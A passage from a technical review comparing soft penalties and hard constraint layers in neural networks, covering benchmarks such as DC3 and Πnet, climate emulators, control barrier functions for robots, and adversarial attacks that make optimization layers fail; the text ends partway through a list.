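With the format mask, the range narrowed to between 94% and 100% of outputs readable, depending on the model. Some models most likely fell short of 100% because some of their outputs hit the length limit before the closing bracket, and a decoder can guarantee the format only of finished text. When the models reasoned in prose first, so that the mask covered only a short answer, at least 99.6% of each model's outputs were readable. Without the mask, the lowest share was 68%.

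These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training, because the models also differ in many other ways. A direct test would run the same model before and after format training, with and without a mask. The two methods can also be used together. *GrammarRL* (2026) combines constrained decoding with reinforcement learning. If a model already assigns most of its probability to valid tokens, the mask removes little, so this kind of training should reduce both the distortion and the number of failures.

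## Benchmark comparisons on numerical problems

Soft and hard methods are easier to compare on numerical problems than on text, because a program can measure how far an output violates each constraint and how much worse it is than the best feasible output. Early evidence favoured soft methods.

### Early results for penalties and multipliers

Márquez-Neila and colleagues trained body-pose networks on 80% of 162,008 images of people walking and tested them on the rest. Six rules required the predicted body to be symmetrical, so that, for example, both forearms had the same length. They trained some networks with a squared penalty on violations. For the others, each training step replaced the rules with linear approximations and solved a linear system for both the Lagrange multipliers and the change in the network's weights. Many researchers had thought this impractical for a network with millions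 of weights, but an iterative solver that never stores the whole matrix made it possible. The networks trained with a penalty and Adam did best, closely followed by those trained with the constrained method and ordinary gradient descent. The constrained methods were on average 10 to 100 times slower, and their predictions broke the rules even on the training images.

The researchers blame the way training samples the rules. Each image has its own six rules, and all the images together have far too many for one linear system, so each step used only a small batch of images (128 chosen at random, or the 16 with the largest violations). A step that satisfied the rules for one batch could break them for the next.

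The linear approximations can also conflict. Suppose a network has only two weights, and two rules require them to lie on circles of radius 10 with centres at (0, 0) and (0, 0.1). The point (1, 10) misses each circle by only 0.05, but the linear approximations there are nearly parallel lines that meet at about (100, 0.05), so the constrained step moves the weights about 100 units away. If the rules stayed the same, the next step would bring the weights back to roughly (10, 0.05), where the circles cross. If the rules change at every step, the weights jump erratically. Márquez-Neila and colleagues reproduced this with 200 spheres in a million dimensions, using 20 at a time, and found that the penalty was more stable than the constrained method and satisfied the rules better.

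This difficulty arises because a single set of weights has to satisfy the constraints for every image. A constraint layer avoids it by solving for each output separately, using only that output's constraints. The study is therefore evidence against one way of training networks, not against constraint layers.

Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2020) made the strongest early case for soft penalties in *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning*. They used already solved examples to train networks to imitate solvers for two problems: setting the generators in a power grid at the lowest cost, and setting the compressors in a gas pipeline. Operators need new settings within minutes as demand changes, and a conventional solver can be too slow. The researchers included a multiplier for each constraint in the loss and updated it after every pass through the data. They report far fewer violations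 than with ordinary training and, in the energy problems, often more accurate predictions.

The gain in accuracy is plausible because the solver's answers all obey the rules, so pushing a network to obey them also pushes it towards the right answer. In the classification task of Ramirez and colleagues, by contrast, the rule conflicted with accuracy.

Multipliers could also handle rules that the constraint layers of the time could not, such as the nonconvex equations for alternating current. Other such rules linked several outputs. For example, a layer that corrects one output at a time cannot make a classifier accept the same share of two groups. But the multiplier method does not prevent violations on new inputs. Fioretto and colleagues mention a final projection as a way to make solutions that violate the rules feasible.

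### DC3 combines equations it solves with inequalities it repairs

Donti, Rolnick and Kolter (2021) also worked on power grids, but their method, DC3 (Deep Constraint Completion and Correction), builds the repair into the network. If a problem has n variables and k independent equations, the network outputs only n − k of the variables, and the completion step uses the equations to determine the rest. The correction step then reduces any violation of the inequalities by gradient descent on the variables the network output, updating the others so that the equations continue to hold.

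Suppose the shares of two users must add up to exactly 1 and the second user may have at most 0.6. The network outputs 0.3 for the first user, and completion gives the second user 0.7, a violation of 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, one correction step on the squared violation changes the shares to (0.32, 0.68). Each step removes a fifth of the remaining violation, so the violation is about 0.011 after ten steps and falls below 0.001 after 21.

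Training passes gradients through both steps. The loss also includes squared penalties on any remaining violations, because the correction is reliable only when it starts close to the feasible set. DC3 is therefore a hybrid that solves the equations but relies on a soft penalty and the correction for the inequalities. For linear rules, the correction provably converges if it runs long enough. For other rules, Donti and colleagues expect it to work in practice but don't prove that it does.

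Their test problem became a standard benchmark. The task is to choose 100 numbers y that minimize

yᵀQy + qᵀy subject to Ay = x and Cy ≤ u

with 50 equations and 50 inequalities. A non-convex version replaces qᵀy with qᵀ sin(y). Only x changes from one problem to the next. The network receives x and trains on the objective itself, so it needs no solved examples.

### Πnet on DC3's benchmark

Grontas and colleagues tested their projection layer, Πnet, on this benchmark and on a larger version with 1,000 variables, 500 equations and 500 inequalities. For each size they generated 10,000 values of x and used 7,952 for training, 1,024 for validation and 1,024 for testing. The backbone had two hidden layers of 200 units each. They compared Πnet with DC3, a conventional solver, and a layer that computed the same projection using JAXopt, a general library for differentiable optimization.

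Πnet met both thresholds given earlier, 0.001 for the violation and 5% for the objective, on the vast majority of the test problems. DC3's objective values were poor on the small non-convex problems, and on the large ones its violations were also far too big to be useful. The JAXopt layer performed better than DC3 but worse than Πnet.

The table gives each method's median time in seconds on the non-convex problems. The solver for these problems was IPOPT, a standard program for nonlinear optimization.

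| Method | Small, one problem | Small, 1,024 problems | Large, one problem | Large, 1,024 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC3 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 | 0.0016 | 0.025 |
| Πnet | 0.0056 | 0.013 | 0.0063 | 0.28 |
| JAXopt layer | 0.013 | 0.14 | 0.058 | 19.4 |
| IPOPT | 0.033 | 42 | 10.2 | 10,720 |

IPOPT took roughly 1,024 times as long to solve 1,024 problems as to solve one, so it evidently solved them one after another. Running it on several processor cores would narrow the gap. IPOPT's speed also depends heavily on the set-up. In a second comparison, Grontas and colleagues list a median of 0.97 seconds for one small problem, about 30 times the figure in the table.

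On convex problems, a conventional solver can be faster than a learned one such as Πnet. OSQP, a solver for quadratic programs, took 0.0006 seconds on one small problem when it could reuse work from earlier problems, while Πnet took 0.0055 seconds. On one large problem, Πnet was about ten times faster than OSQP. A learned solver is therefore worth using when problems are large or non-convex, or when they arrive in batches.

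Training times differ just as much. On the small non-convex problems, Πnet took 4 seconds on a GPU and 28 seconds on a CPU to make 25 passes through the data. A layer built with cvxpylayers took about 10 minutes. Both reached objective values about 0.35% above the solver's, with almost no constraint violation. The two layers compute the same projection, so Πnet's advantage over cvxpylayers is speed. On the large problems, the JAXopt layer took about 14 hours to make 12 passes, while Πnet made 50 and DC3 its usual 1,000. The small number of passes probably explains part of the JAXopt layer's weaker result.

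Much of Πnet's speed comes from numerical preparation. Before training, a program rescales the constraint matrix and automatically tunes two settings on 150 validation inputs. On the large problems, the tuned layer needed 350 iterations without the rescaling and 50 with it. The tuning took about two minutes, and Grontas and colleagues don't list it among the set-up steps included in their training times.

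Grontas and colleagues ran DC3 themselves. With its default settings, it diverged on the large problems, as RAYEN's developers had also observed. They then tried smaller step sizes for the correction and found that 10⁻⁸ allowed the network to learn. They also tried a weaker penalty and 50 correction steps instead of 10, but neither solved the problem. This was a reasonable effort, but they changed these settings one at a time, and a joint search might have found better ones.

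Tests by Aebersold and colleagues suggest that poor tuning is not DC3's main problem. They tuned DC3 with the same 32-trial automatic search as most other methods, but it still failed on four of the six synthetic problems described earlier. One of these has more equations than variables, so DC3 cannot use its completion step. They attribute the other three failures to that step as well, because its updates are undamped and go wrong when the equations are nearly dependent.

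None of these results compare a constraint layer with a plain penalty, because DC3 also repairs its outputs. Grontas and colleagues make that comparison only on a small control problem, in which a point has to move towards a target outside the area it may enter. Πnet satisfied the constraints to within 0.001 in all 1,000 tests, and its objective was about 0.02% above the optimum. They also trained the same backbone with a penalty instead, using two weights. The larger weight enforced the constraints but gave worse paths, and the smaller one did not enforce them. They tested only these two weights, so another might have done well.

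### Projecting during training or only in use

Training with penalties and adding the projection afterwards takes less computation, but Grontas and colleagues give a one-variable example in which this can miss the best feasible answer. The objective is lowest at y = x + 2, which violates the constraint y ≤ x. If the network has learned to output x + 2, projection moves the output to y = x, but the best feasible answer is y = x − 2, where the objective has another low point.

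The same thing can happen with a convex objective. Suppose the objective in the example with two users is

(y₁ − 0.9)² + 4(y₂ − 0.6)²

so that cutting the second user's share costs more. A network trained without the limit outputs (0.9, 0.6), and projection gives (0.65, 0.35), with an objective of 0.31. The best feasible answer is (0.5, 0.5), with an objective of 0.20. A network that trains through the projection can reach it by outputting (0.75, 0.75), for example, which the layer then reduces by 0.25 for each user.

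If the objective is linear, training without constraints may fail because the objective keeps improving as the output grows, so the network diverges. A strong enough penalty can prevent this.

Grontas and colleagues compared two networks on the small non-convex benchmark. They trained one with penalties and projected its outputs only after training, and they trained the other through the projection. After about 8 seconds of training each, the average objective was 2.2% above the solver's for the first network and 0.22% above it for the second. Violations were the same because both networks' final outputs went through the same projection. With 50 seconds of training, the gap for the network trained through the projection fell to 0.07%, while the penalty-trained network did not improve with more time or tuning.

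The difference is tenfold, but an average of 2.2% is still well within the benchmark's 5% tolerance. Whether this matters depends on the application. Aebersold and colleagues found a much larger difference on the problem with two coupled blocks of variables.

Adding the repair after training can also fail to restore feasibility. Aebersold and colleagues tested this on a simplified chip layout problem in which 30 rectangles must not overlap. In eight of ten training runs, a multiplier method with the repair added afterwards produced layouts without overlaps, and its objective was nearly as good as their own method's. In the other two runs, large violations remained even after the repair.

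### Penalties in training and projection in use

Training through a projection has a problem of its own, because the layer discards part of the gradient. In *Only Project Once*, from October 2026, Aebersold and colleagues show how this can stop training altogether. They minimized

(y₁ − 0.5)² + (y₂ − 0.5)² subject to 10y₁ = 0 and 0.01 sin(5y₂) + 0.1y₁ = 0

and computed the objective on the output after one repair step. The network stayed near its starting point for the whole run, with gradients about four orders of magnitude smaller than when they computed the objective on the raw output. With the raw output, training converged normally. It also went well when they used the raw output for the first half of training and the repaired output for the second, so the damage occurs only early on.

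This example is extreme because the two equations hold only at isolated points, where y₁ is 0 and y₂ is a multiple of 0.63. The repaired output cannot move in any direction and remain feasible, so its gradient is almost zero. The objective on the raw output pulls the network towards (0.5, 0.5), and the feasible point nearest to that, about (0, 0.63), is the best solution.

The effect also appeared on the six synthetic problems, though less severely. Moving the objective from the raw output to the repaired output raised the worst average objective across the six from 0.08 to 0.84 and lowered feasibility from 100% to 99%.

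Πnet computes its objective on projected outputs from the first training step and still trains well. Aebersold and colleagues didn't test Πnet, so the reason is uncertain, but the shape of the feasible set probably explains the difference. In DC3's small benchmark, 50 equations on 100 variables leave 50 free directions, minus any that binding inequalities remove. The set is also convex, so the network can move between any two feasible points without leaving the set. Aebersold and colleagues suggest that some other repair methods avoid the problem because they begin training with penalties or relaxed rules and start projecting later. They considered such a warm-up but left it out to keep their method simple.

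Their own method uses penalties throughout training and relies on projection only in use. For a raw output r, let r′ be the output after one repair step and cₖ the violation of rule k. The loss is

f(r) + Σ wₖcₖ(r) + w_d‖r′ − r‖

The last term penalizes the distance that the repair has to cover. The weights change after every training step:

wₖ ← max(0, wₖ + γ · min(log₁₀(cₖ(r′)/τ), D))

Here τ is the violation the designer tolerates, γ sets the speed and D limits the size of each increase. The distance weight w_d follows the same formula, with the distance in place of the violation. These weights grow with the violation left after the repair, whereas an ordinary multiplier grows with the violation of the raw output. The limit on the total of two shares is linear, so one repair step practically satisfies it, and its weight stays at zero. If the output (0.9, 0.6) must lie on the unit circle,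 one step leaves a violation of 0.006, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.0001, so the weight rises. Training therefore puts more weight on the rules that are hard for the projection to repair.

At inference, the method takes up to ten repair steps. Training doesn't pass gradients through these steps, which saves a lot of memory. In the aircraft-design test, where several neural networks evaluate each design, other repair methods ran out of memory. The method's designs were about as good as those of a conventional solver. A multiplier method without repair produced feasible designs 99% of the time, but its aircraft had about a third less range.

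On a power grid with 57 nodes, the largest violation averaged 0.0015, compared with 0.0053 for DC3, and training took under four hours, compared with almost ten. The multiplier method trained in 78 seconds, but its largest violation was 11, which fell to 0.38 when repair was applied to the trained network's outputs. The method did much worse here than the results of Fioretto and colleagues would suggest, but their networks learned from solved examples, while this one had only the objective and the constraints. Even 0.0015 exceeds the tolerance of 0.001 that Grontas and colleagues use.

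Strong pressure to satisfy a difficult rule can also worsen the objective. In a test with an extremely curved equation, Aebersold and colleagues reached 99.9% feasibility with an average objective of 11.8, where 0 is the best possible. Multipliers with repair in use reached 76% feasibility and an objective of 2.7. Part of this gap may come from infeasible outputs, which can score better than any feasible output.

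Aebersold and colleagues tuned every method themselves on the six synthetic problems, then reported results for the same problems with new random seeds. This treats the methods fairly but doesn't show how well the settings transfer to other problems. On the chip layout, where every method used default settings, two rival repair methods produced no feasible layouts. Aebersold and colleagues think extensive tuning would have helped these two methods.

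### What the benchmarks leave out

In DC3's benchmark, "non-convex" refers only to the objective. The feasible set is always a convex region with flat sides, which projection layers handle best. The matrices A and C also stay the same for every problem, so Πnet can do its most compute-intensive calculation, a pseudoinverse, once before training. If the matrix changed with the input, the layer would have to repeat that calculation each time, and the amount of computation would grow with the cube of the problem size instead of the square.

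The restriction to convex sets also affects applications. Grontas and colleagues used Πnet to plan the movements of up to 15 vehicles at once, with guaranteed limits on position, speed and acceleration. They left collision avoidance between vehicles to future work because it is not a convex constraint. The tests by Aebersold and colleagues include non-convex constraints, but there the repair is not guaranteed to succeed from an arbitrary starting point.

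In all these benchmarks, the researchers knew the formal constraints exactly and could evaluate them with a program. Grontas and colleagues also generated DC3's problems so that each had a feasible solution, and they drew the test inputs from the same source as the training inputs. If the test inputs came from a different source, a method that projects exactly onto a nonempty convex set could produce worse objective values, but its outputs would still be feasible. Feasibility is less secure for DC3 and the method of Aebersold and colleagues, because their repairs work best when the trained network's output is already close to the feasible set.

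## Tests under distribution shift

Networks in use often receive inputs unlike their training data, for example because the climate has warmed or a robot has entered an unfamiliar building. Researchers call this distribution shift. The effect of a soft penalty may weaken on such inputs, but an exact projection still enforces the rule as written, provided that the feasible set isn't empty and the solver converges.

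*CG4AI* (Magnouche, Driouch and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this, stating that OptNet enforces feasibility for inputs in the forward pass but "not for arbitrary unseen inputs". However, the forward pass is the computation that turns an input into an output, so the network runs one for every input, including unseen ones. *CG4AI* also objects that projection methods must solve an optimization problem for every new input, but this is why their guarantee extends to new inputs. The statement about OptNet is right only in special cases, such as when the feasible set is empty or the layer learned its constraints from data, as in the Sudoku experiment.

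The limitation applies better to the paper's own method, which averages the outputs of several networks. A linear program chooses the weights of the average so that it satisfies linear rules on a list of inputs. The guarantee covers only that list, because nothing checks the output when the system is in use. The method can also search for inputs that break the rules and add them to the list, but for most networks the search may miss some. In one test, the rule required the correct digit to receive a high enough probability on each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The rule held on all 1,000, but the system classified only about 86% of 2,000 new images correctly. No constraint layer could have enforced this rule on new images either, because it would need to know the correct digit.

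### Climate emulators in a warmer world

The eddies that form clouds are between 100 metres and 10 kilometres wide, too small for a global climate model to include in a century-long simulation. A neural network can instead learn their effect from short, detailed simulations. Such a network may create or destroy energy, which matters because the warming influence of carbon dioxide is only on the order of 1 watt per square metre.

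Beucler, Rasp and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling*, compared soft and hard constraints as ways to prevent this. Their networks received 304 numbers describing one column of the atmosphere and predicted 218 numbers describing the effects of clouds on it, such as heating and moistening at each height. The predictions had to satisfy four linear equations, covering energy, water, solar radiation and terrestrial radiation. Some networks were trained with a soft penalty for violating these equations. In the hard version, the backbone produced 214 of the outputs and a fixed layer computed the other four from the equations, much like the completion step in DC3.

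All the networks were trained on three months of simulated weather on an ocean-covered planet, then tested in a similar climate and in one with a surface 4 K warmer everywhere. The table gives the mean squared error and the mean squared constraint violation, both in W²/m⁴.

| Model | Error, familiar climate | Error, 4 K warmer | Violation, familiar climate | Violation, 4 K warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
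| Linear regression | 295 | 747 | 28 | 265 |
| Unconstrained network | 156 | 633 | 458 | 300,000 |
| Penalty, weight 0.01 | 154 | 471 | 125 | 2,000 |
| Penalty, weight 0.5 | 177 | 496 | 5 | 470 |
| Hard constraint | 169 | 567 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

The hard constraint held to rounding error in both climates. With the stronger penalty, the violation grew 94-fold in the warmer climate, and its square root rose from about 2 to 22 watts per square metre, far above the carbon dioxide signal. The penalty still had some effect, since the unconstrained network's violation grew about 650-fold and ended far higher. But even linear regression violated the laws less there than either penalized network.

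The networks rank differently on accuracy. Both penalized networks had smaller errors in the warmer climate than the hard-constrained network, and all three were more accurate than the unconstrained one. Beucler and colleagues concluded that every kind of constraint helped the network generalize.

Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion a year later in *Towards Physically-Consistent, Data-Driven Models of Convection* (2020). They trained on 42 million samples and focused on the Tropics of the warmer planet. The unconstrained, penalized and hard-constrained networks all made extremely large errors there, such as overestimating by a factor of five how much convection moistens the air.

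The two findings are compatible. The first is that constrained networks do better than an unconstrained one when averaged over the planet, though their error is still about three times as large as in the familiar climate. The second concerns how accurate the predictions are where the inputs are most unfamiliar. Outside the Tropics, a column that warms by 4 K resembles training columns from nearer the Equator. In the Tropics, the temperatures go beyond anything in the training data, and the 2019 paper had already warned that the networks would probably do poorly there.

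Conservation laws can't prevent such errors, because they fix only four combinations of the 218 outputs. Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, make this precise. Suppose two outputs must add up to a known total, and let e₁ and e₂ be their errors. The squared violation is then

(e₁ + e₂)² = e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂

A hard constraint sets the left side to zero, so the errors must cancel, but they can still be large. If two users should receive 0.8 and 0.2 of a shared capacity, an output of (0.3, 0.7) has the right total but is off by 0.5 for each user. Similarly, the climate network can put too much moisture at one height and too little at another.

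The 2021 experiments fit this explanation. The hard-constrained network predicted the sum of the heating and moistening terms in the energy equation more accurately than the other networks did, but it was no more accurate on the individual terms. In the familiar climate, its overall error was within 3% of the best unconstrained network's. Beucler and colleagues repeat that obeying the laws doesn't ensure good predictions far outside the training set.

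Changing the variables did help in the Tropics. The amount of water vapour that air can hold rises exponentially with temperature, so a warmer climate produces humidity values outside the network's training data. Relative humidity, the share of that limit actually reached, changes much less. In the 2020 experiments, Beucler and colleagues used it as an input and also rescaled the outputs by the energy that the surface supplies at each temperature. Both changes improved the predictions significantly by turning part of the extrapolation into interpolation, which no constraint on the outputs had done. Errors remained because convection reaches higher in a warmer atmosphere.

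Hard constraints can also improve accuracy when the rule carries more information about the answer. In *Hard-Constrained Deep Learning for Climate Downscaling*, Harder, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) trained networks to turn coarse maps of atmospheric water into finer ones. Each coarse pixel had to equal the average of the 16 fine pixels that replaced it. A simple constraint layer adds the same amount to all 16 so that their average matches the coarse pixel.

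One test used training data from 1950 to 2000 and test data from 2011 to 2020. The unconstrained network had a typical error of 0.661 kilograms of water per square metre, and the constraint layer reduced this to 0.575 with no violation. When training and test data came from the same years, the errors were 0.657 and 0.580. The constraint layer therefore helped slightly more under the shift, but the unconstrained network's error barely changed, so this shift was mild. The test on later years didn't include a network trained with a soft penalty.

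### Control barrier functions

A robot or vehicle needs more than a rule for each output, because an action that is harmless now can make a later collision unavoidable. A control barrier function b turns a rule about the state of the system into a rule about its next action. It is nonnegative in the safe set, and every action must satisfy

(rate of change of b) ≥ −p · b

where p is a positive number. The system may approach the edge of the safe set, but more and more slowly as it gets closer. If the condition holds at every moment, b never falls below its starting value times e^(−pt), so it never becomes negative.

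For many machines, the rate of change of b depends linearly on the action, so the condition is a linear inequality. Finding the permitted action closest to the one a network proposes then means solving a small quadratic program (QP). *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) puts this QP at the end of a neural network and trains through it with OptNet's method. The layers before the QP supply both the proposed action and p.

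One of their examples is a car that must keep a distance of at least 1.8 seconds times its speed. For a stationary obstacle at distance z and a car with speed v and acceleration u, the barrier function is b = z − 1.8v. Its rate of change is −v − 1.8u, which gives the condition

1.8u ≤ −v + p(z − 1.8v)

Suppose the car travels at 10 metres per second, the obstacle is 24 metres away and p is 1. Then b is 6, and u can be at most (−10 + 6)/1.8 = −2.22 metres per second squared. If the backbone outputs −1, the layer changes it to −2.22. With p = 2, the limit would be +1.11 and the output would pass unchanged. A larger p lets the car brake later without giving up the guarantee, so the backbone can learn p freely.

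The guarantee assumes that the layer recomputes the action continuously. If it recomputes the action every tenth of a second, the car in the example has a b of 5.411 after the first step, slightly below the guaranteed 5.429. Xiao and colleagues saw this effect in a traffic-merging simulation. When they trained on an optimal controller that drives exactly at the limit, the gap could fall slightly below 1.8 seconds.

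The QP must also have a solution. At a distance of 18 metres, b is zero and the car must brake at 5.56 whatever p is. If its brakes can manage only 5, no action satisfies both the barrier condition and the brake limit. The car could still stop within 10 metres and avoid the obstacle, but the theorem no longer applies. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists such infeasible QPs among the main open problems of barrier methods, along with deadlock, in which a machine stays safe but stops making progress.

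Xiao and colleagues trained a simulated wheeled robot to drive around a round obstacle with a radius of 6 metres, then made the obstacle larger. BarrierNet avoided it at every size. A filter with a fixed p also avoided it, but took wider detours than necessary. An ordinary network drove the same path each time and hit the larger obstacles. It could hardly adapt, because its input didn't include the obstacle's size, whereas the barrier condition contained the new radius. The experiment confirms that a constraint enforced while the network is in use can respond to a change that is absent from the backbone's input.

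### A robot dog on unfamiliar maps

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) tested a more elaborate filter on a four-legged robot that must reach a goal without hitting anything. The robot learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The filter deals with weak brakes directly by predicting, before each action, what would happen if the robot began to stop, and checking that it would stay clear of obstacles for the next four seconds. With 120 laser measurements and 20 moments, this gives 2,400 conditions, plus others for the present and the end of the manoeuvre.

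A QP with so many constraints is slow, so the filter combines the safety margins c₁, c₂, … into a single number:

−(1/κ) · log(e^(−κc₁) + e^(−κc₂) + …)

The combined number is never larger than the smallest margin, so if it is nonnegative, all the conditions hold. At the setting used, κ = 50, it understates the smallest margin by at most about 0.16. Its barrier condition is a single linear inequality, and a formula like the one for the two users gives the closest permitted action. The filter takes 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 31 for the full QP.

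Training used five simulated maps with round obstacles of equal size. On these maps, the trained robot reached its goal in 95.1% of attempts with the filter off and 99.7% with it on. A second robot, trained with a simpler barrier filter that checks only the present moment, succeeded in 76.6% of attempts with its filter off and 90.1% with it on. Training with a filter had therefore taught both robots to avoid most collisions on their own, and the filters prevented many of the rest.

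The three shifted maps were increasingly different from the training maps. The first had more obstacles, the second had narrower gaps, and the third had obstacles of new sizes and shapes with even narrower gaps. The table gives success rates in percent. The method in the first row has no filter, and the others were tested with their filters active.

| Method | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift | Real map 1 | Real map 2 |
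|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for collisions only | 34.2 | 20.8 | 17.4 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Barrier filter, present moment only | 69.0 | 48.4 | 33.8 | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| SAFTER's conditions, solved as a QP | 99.4 | 75.0 | 67.4 | – | – |
| SAFTER | 98.8 | 88.6 | 61.4 | 73.3 | 76.7 |

The two methods that check a stopping manoeuvre did far better than the others. Although these two enforce the same conditions, one scored 14 points higher on the medium map and the other scored 6 points higher on the high map, so small differences in this table mean little. The real-world figures come from 30 attempts per map.

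None of SAFTER's unsuccessful attempts in simulation ran out of time. All of them ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the outer wall, including 38.6% of attempts on the high-shift map. This doesn't contradict the safety theorem, but it shows how much the theorem assumes:

- the robot starts in a state from which it can stop safely, and a permitted action always exists;
- the filter acts continuously, whereas the real one updates ten times a second;
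- the stopping manoeuvre is safe between the moments checked, which are 0.2 seconds apart;
- the body follows a simplified model in which a robot moving at 2 metres per second can stop within 25 centimetres;
- the laser measurements are accurate and show every relevant obstacle, and no obstacle moves.

The published failure rates don't separate collisions from falls, so they can't show which assumption failed most often.

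Success still depended heavily on the trained network. In another experiment, Cinun and Hu trained and tested a second version with the same filter, but computed the gradients as if the filter never altered an action. On the high-shift map, this version's success rate was 6.2%, compared with 61.4% for the original.

A filter that worked perfectly would have prevented this. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define a perfect filter as one that changes an action only if it would take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can remain safe forever. They prove that with such a filter the system stays safe under any policy, however badly trained, if it starts in that set and its dynamics don't change. They also prove that the best policy learned with the filter performs as well as the best safe policy. If a change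 of policy raises failures from 39% to 94%, the filter is far from perfect in the conditions of the test. (Some of the difference could come from falls, which SAFTER's conditions don't cover.)

By default, the reward in SAFTER includes a small soft penalty whenever the filter corrects an action. Removing this penalty raised success on the harder, high-shift map from 61.4% to 76.2%. Failures fell to 20.6%, and the few remaining attempts ran out of time. On the low-shift map, success dropped slightly, from 98.8% to 95.6%. A robot that learns to avoid corrections on familiar maps may rely on habits that fit only those maps, though Cinun and Hu didn't test this explanation.

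### Lagrange multipliers in reinforcement learning

The usual soft alternative to a filter is a Lagrange multiplier that limits the expected total cost of violations. Oh and colleagues object that this, like any constraint on an average, permits failures in individual runs. On new maps, the average can also exceed the limit, because the multiplier stops adjusting when training ends and the statistical guarantees cover only the training distribution.

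The penalty-only robot in the table gives some idea of how large the rise can be. Its reward included a fixed penalty of 20 for each collision or fall. In a separate study of learning speed, robots trained this way reached a 90% success rate on the training maps. On the low-shift map, 65.8% of attempts failed, and on the high-shift map, 82.6% did. These numbers don't carry over directly to Lagrangian methods, because a multiplier might find a better weight than the fixed penalty and produce a more careful robot.

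A filter doesn't always prevent such a collapse. SEA-Nav, a rival navigation method in the same tests, also has a filter, but on the training maps the filter raised success only from 89.7% to 91.2%. SEA-Nav succeeded in 93.8% of attempts on the low-shift map, 50.6% on the medium one and none on the high one, so its good result under a mild shift did not predict its results under larger shifts.

### When the constraint depends on perception

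In the numerical benchmarks, the values in the constraints were known exactly, but a vehicle has to measure them. Xiao and colleagues note that an obstacle's position and speed can come from a tracking network that processes raw sensor data. The barrier condition then holds for the tracker's estimates, which may differ from the obstacle's true position and speed.

The car in the earlier example is travelling at 10 metres per second, 24 metres from an obstacle, with p = 1. It needs to brake at 2.22 metres per second squared or more. If the tracker reports a distance of 30 metres, the computed b is 12 instead of 6, and the layer permits any acceleration up to +1.11, so the backbone can make the car speed up. The QP has an exact solution and the recorded violation is zero, although the action breaks the condition for the real distance.

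Errors of this kind are especially likely under distribution shift because the tracker is also a network that learned from examples, so the same unfamiliar scene can cause errors in both the backbone and the constraint. The maps of atmospheric water also have this problem. The layer forces the fine pixels to average to the coarse input, so it passes any bias in that input on to the output, as Harder and colleagues point out.

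An engineer can allow for perception errors with a safety margin. If the tracker never overestimates a distance by more than 6 metres, subtracting 6 metres from every reading restores the guarantee, and the car in the example brakes as it should. But that limit must also hold in unfamiliar scenes. If it comes from tests on familiar scenes, the hard constraint depends on a statistical estimate that the shift may have made wrong.

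## Tests with adversarial inputs

An adversary searches for difficult inputs, which distribution shift produces only by accident. An attacker who knows a network's weights can hold them fixed and run gradient descent on the input, changing an image step by step until the output is wrong.

An attacker may want an output that breaks a rule, an output that obeys the rules but is wrong, or no output at all. A constraint layer prevents violations as long as the feasible set isn't empty and the solver works. But it doesn't stop a wrong output that obeys the rules, such as one that swaps the two users' shares. Similarly, a language model's reply can match the required format exactly and still contain harmful content.

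The layer can also make the network more likely to return no output. An ordinary network almost always returns numbers, but a layer that has to solve an optimization problem may not find a solution.

### How far a small change can move the output

Write P(r) for the projection of r onto a fixed convex set. For any two raw outputs r and r′,

‖P(r) − P(r′)‖ ≤ ‖r − r′‖

so the projection never amplifies a disturbance. For example, moving the raw output from (0.9, 0.6) to (1.0, 0.6), a distance of 0.1, moves the projection from (0.65, 0.35) to (0.7, 0.3), a distance of 0.07.

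For the proof, note that a step from P(r) towards another feasible point never leads closer to r, because the set is convex. This means that (r − P(r)) · (P(r′) − P(r)) ≤ 0. The same holds with r and r′ exchanged. Adding the two inequalities gives

‖P(r) − P(r′)‖² ≤ (r − r′) · (P(r) − P(r′))

The right-hand side is at most ‖r − r′‖ times ‖P(r) − P(r′)‖, and dividing by the second factor gives the result.

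This property covers only the last step of the computation. If a barely visible change to an image moves the backbone's output far, the projected output can move far too. Layers that don't compute the closest point may also amplify changes slightly. With the limit of 0.95 on the first user, HardNet maps (0.8, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.6) to (0.9, 0.1), so a change of 0.1 in its input becomes a change of 0.14 in its output.

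There is no such limit when the feasible set depends on the input. Suppose the network reads the following rules from an image:

y₁ + y₂ = 1

y₁ + 1.01y₂ = 1.002

Suppose a layer's output must satisfy x + y = 1 and x + 1.01y = 1.002, where the network reads the coefficient 1.01 from an image. The only solution is (0.8, 0.2). If an attacker changes the image so that the network reads 1.001 instead, the only solution is (−1, 2). The two equations describe nearly parallel lines, so a slight tilt in one moves their crossing point far away. If the coefficient becomes exactly 1, the lines never meet and the layer has no valid output.

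### Making the solver fail

*Beyond NaN* (Wong, Kinsey and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that exploits this weakness by targeting the condition number of the matrix A in the layer's equations Ay = b. The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions, and the condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. For the two equations above, it is about 402, and changing the coefficient 1.01 to 1.001 raises it to about 4,002. If that coefficient is 1, the smallest singular value is zero, so the condition number is infinite and the matrix is singular. When the matrix is close to singular, rounding errors grow until the solver returns NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for an undefined result.

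The most effective attack starts from the matrix that the network produces for an ordinary input and sets one row or column to zero, which makes the matrix singular. Gradient descent then looks for an input that makes the network produce this altered matrix. Wong and colleagues tried the attack on networks that end in OptNet's solver, in four settings:

- two synthetic tasks, with matrices of 40 × 50 and 50 × 50 entries;
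- Jigsaw Sudoku, in which the network has to read both the given digits and the irregular regions from a picture;
- speed planning for a car, based on a picture of a traffic sign and the car's current state.

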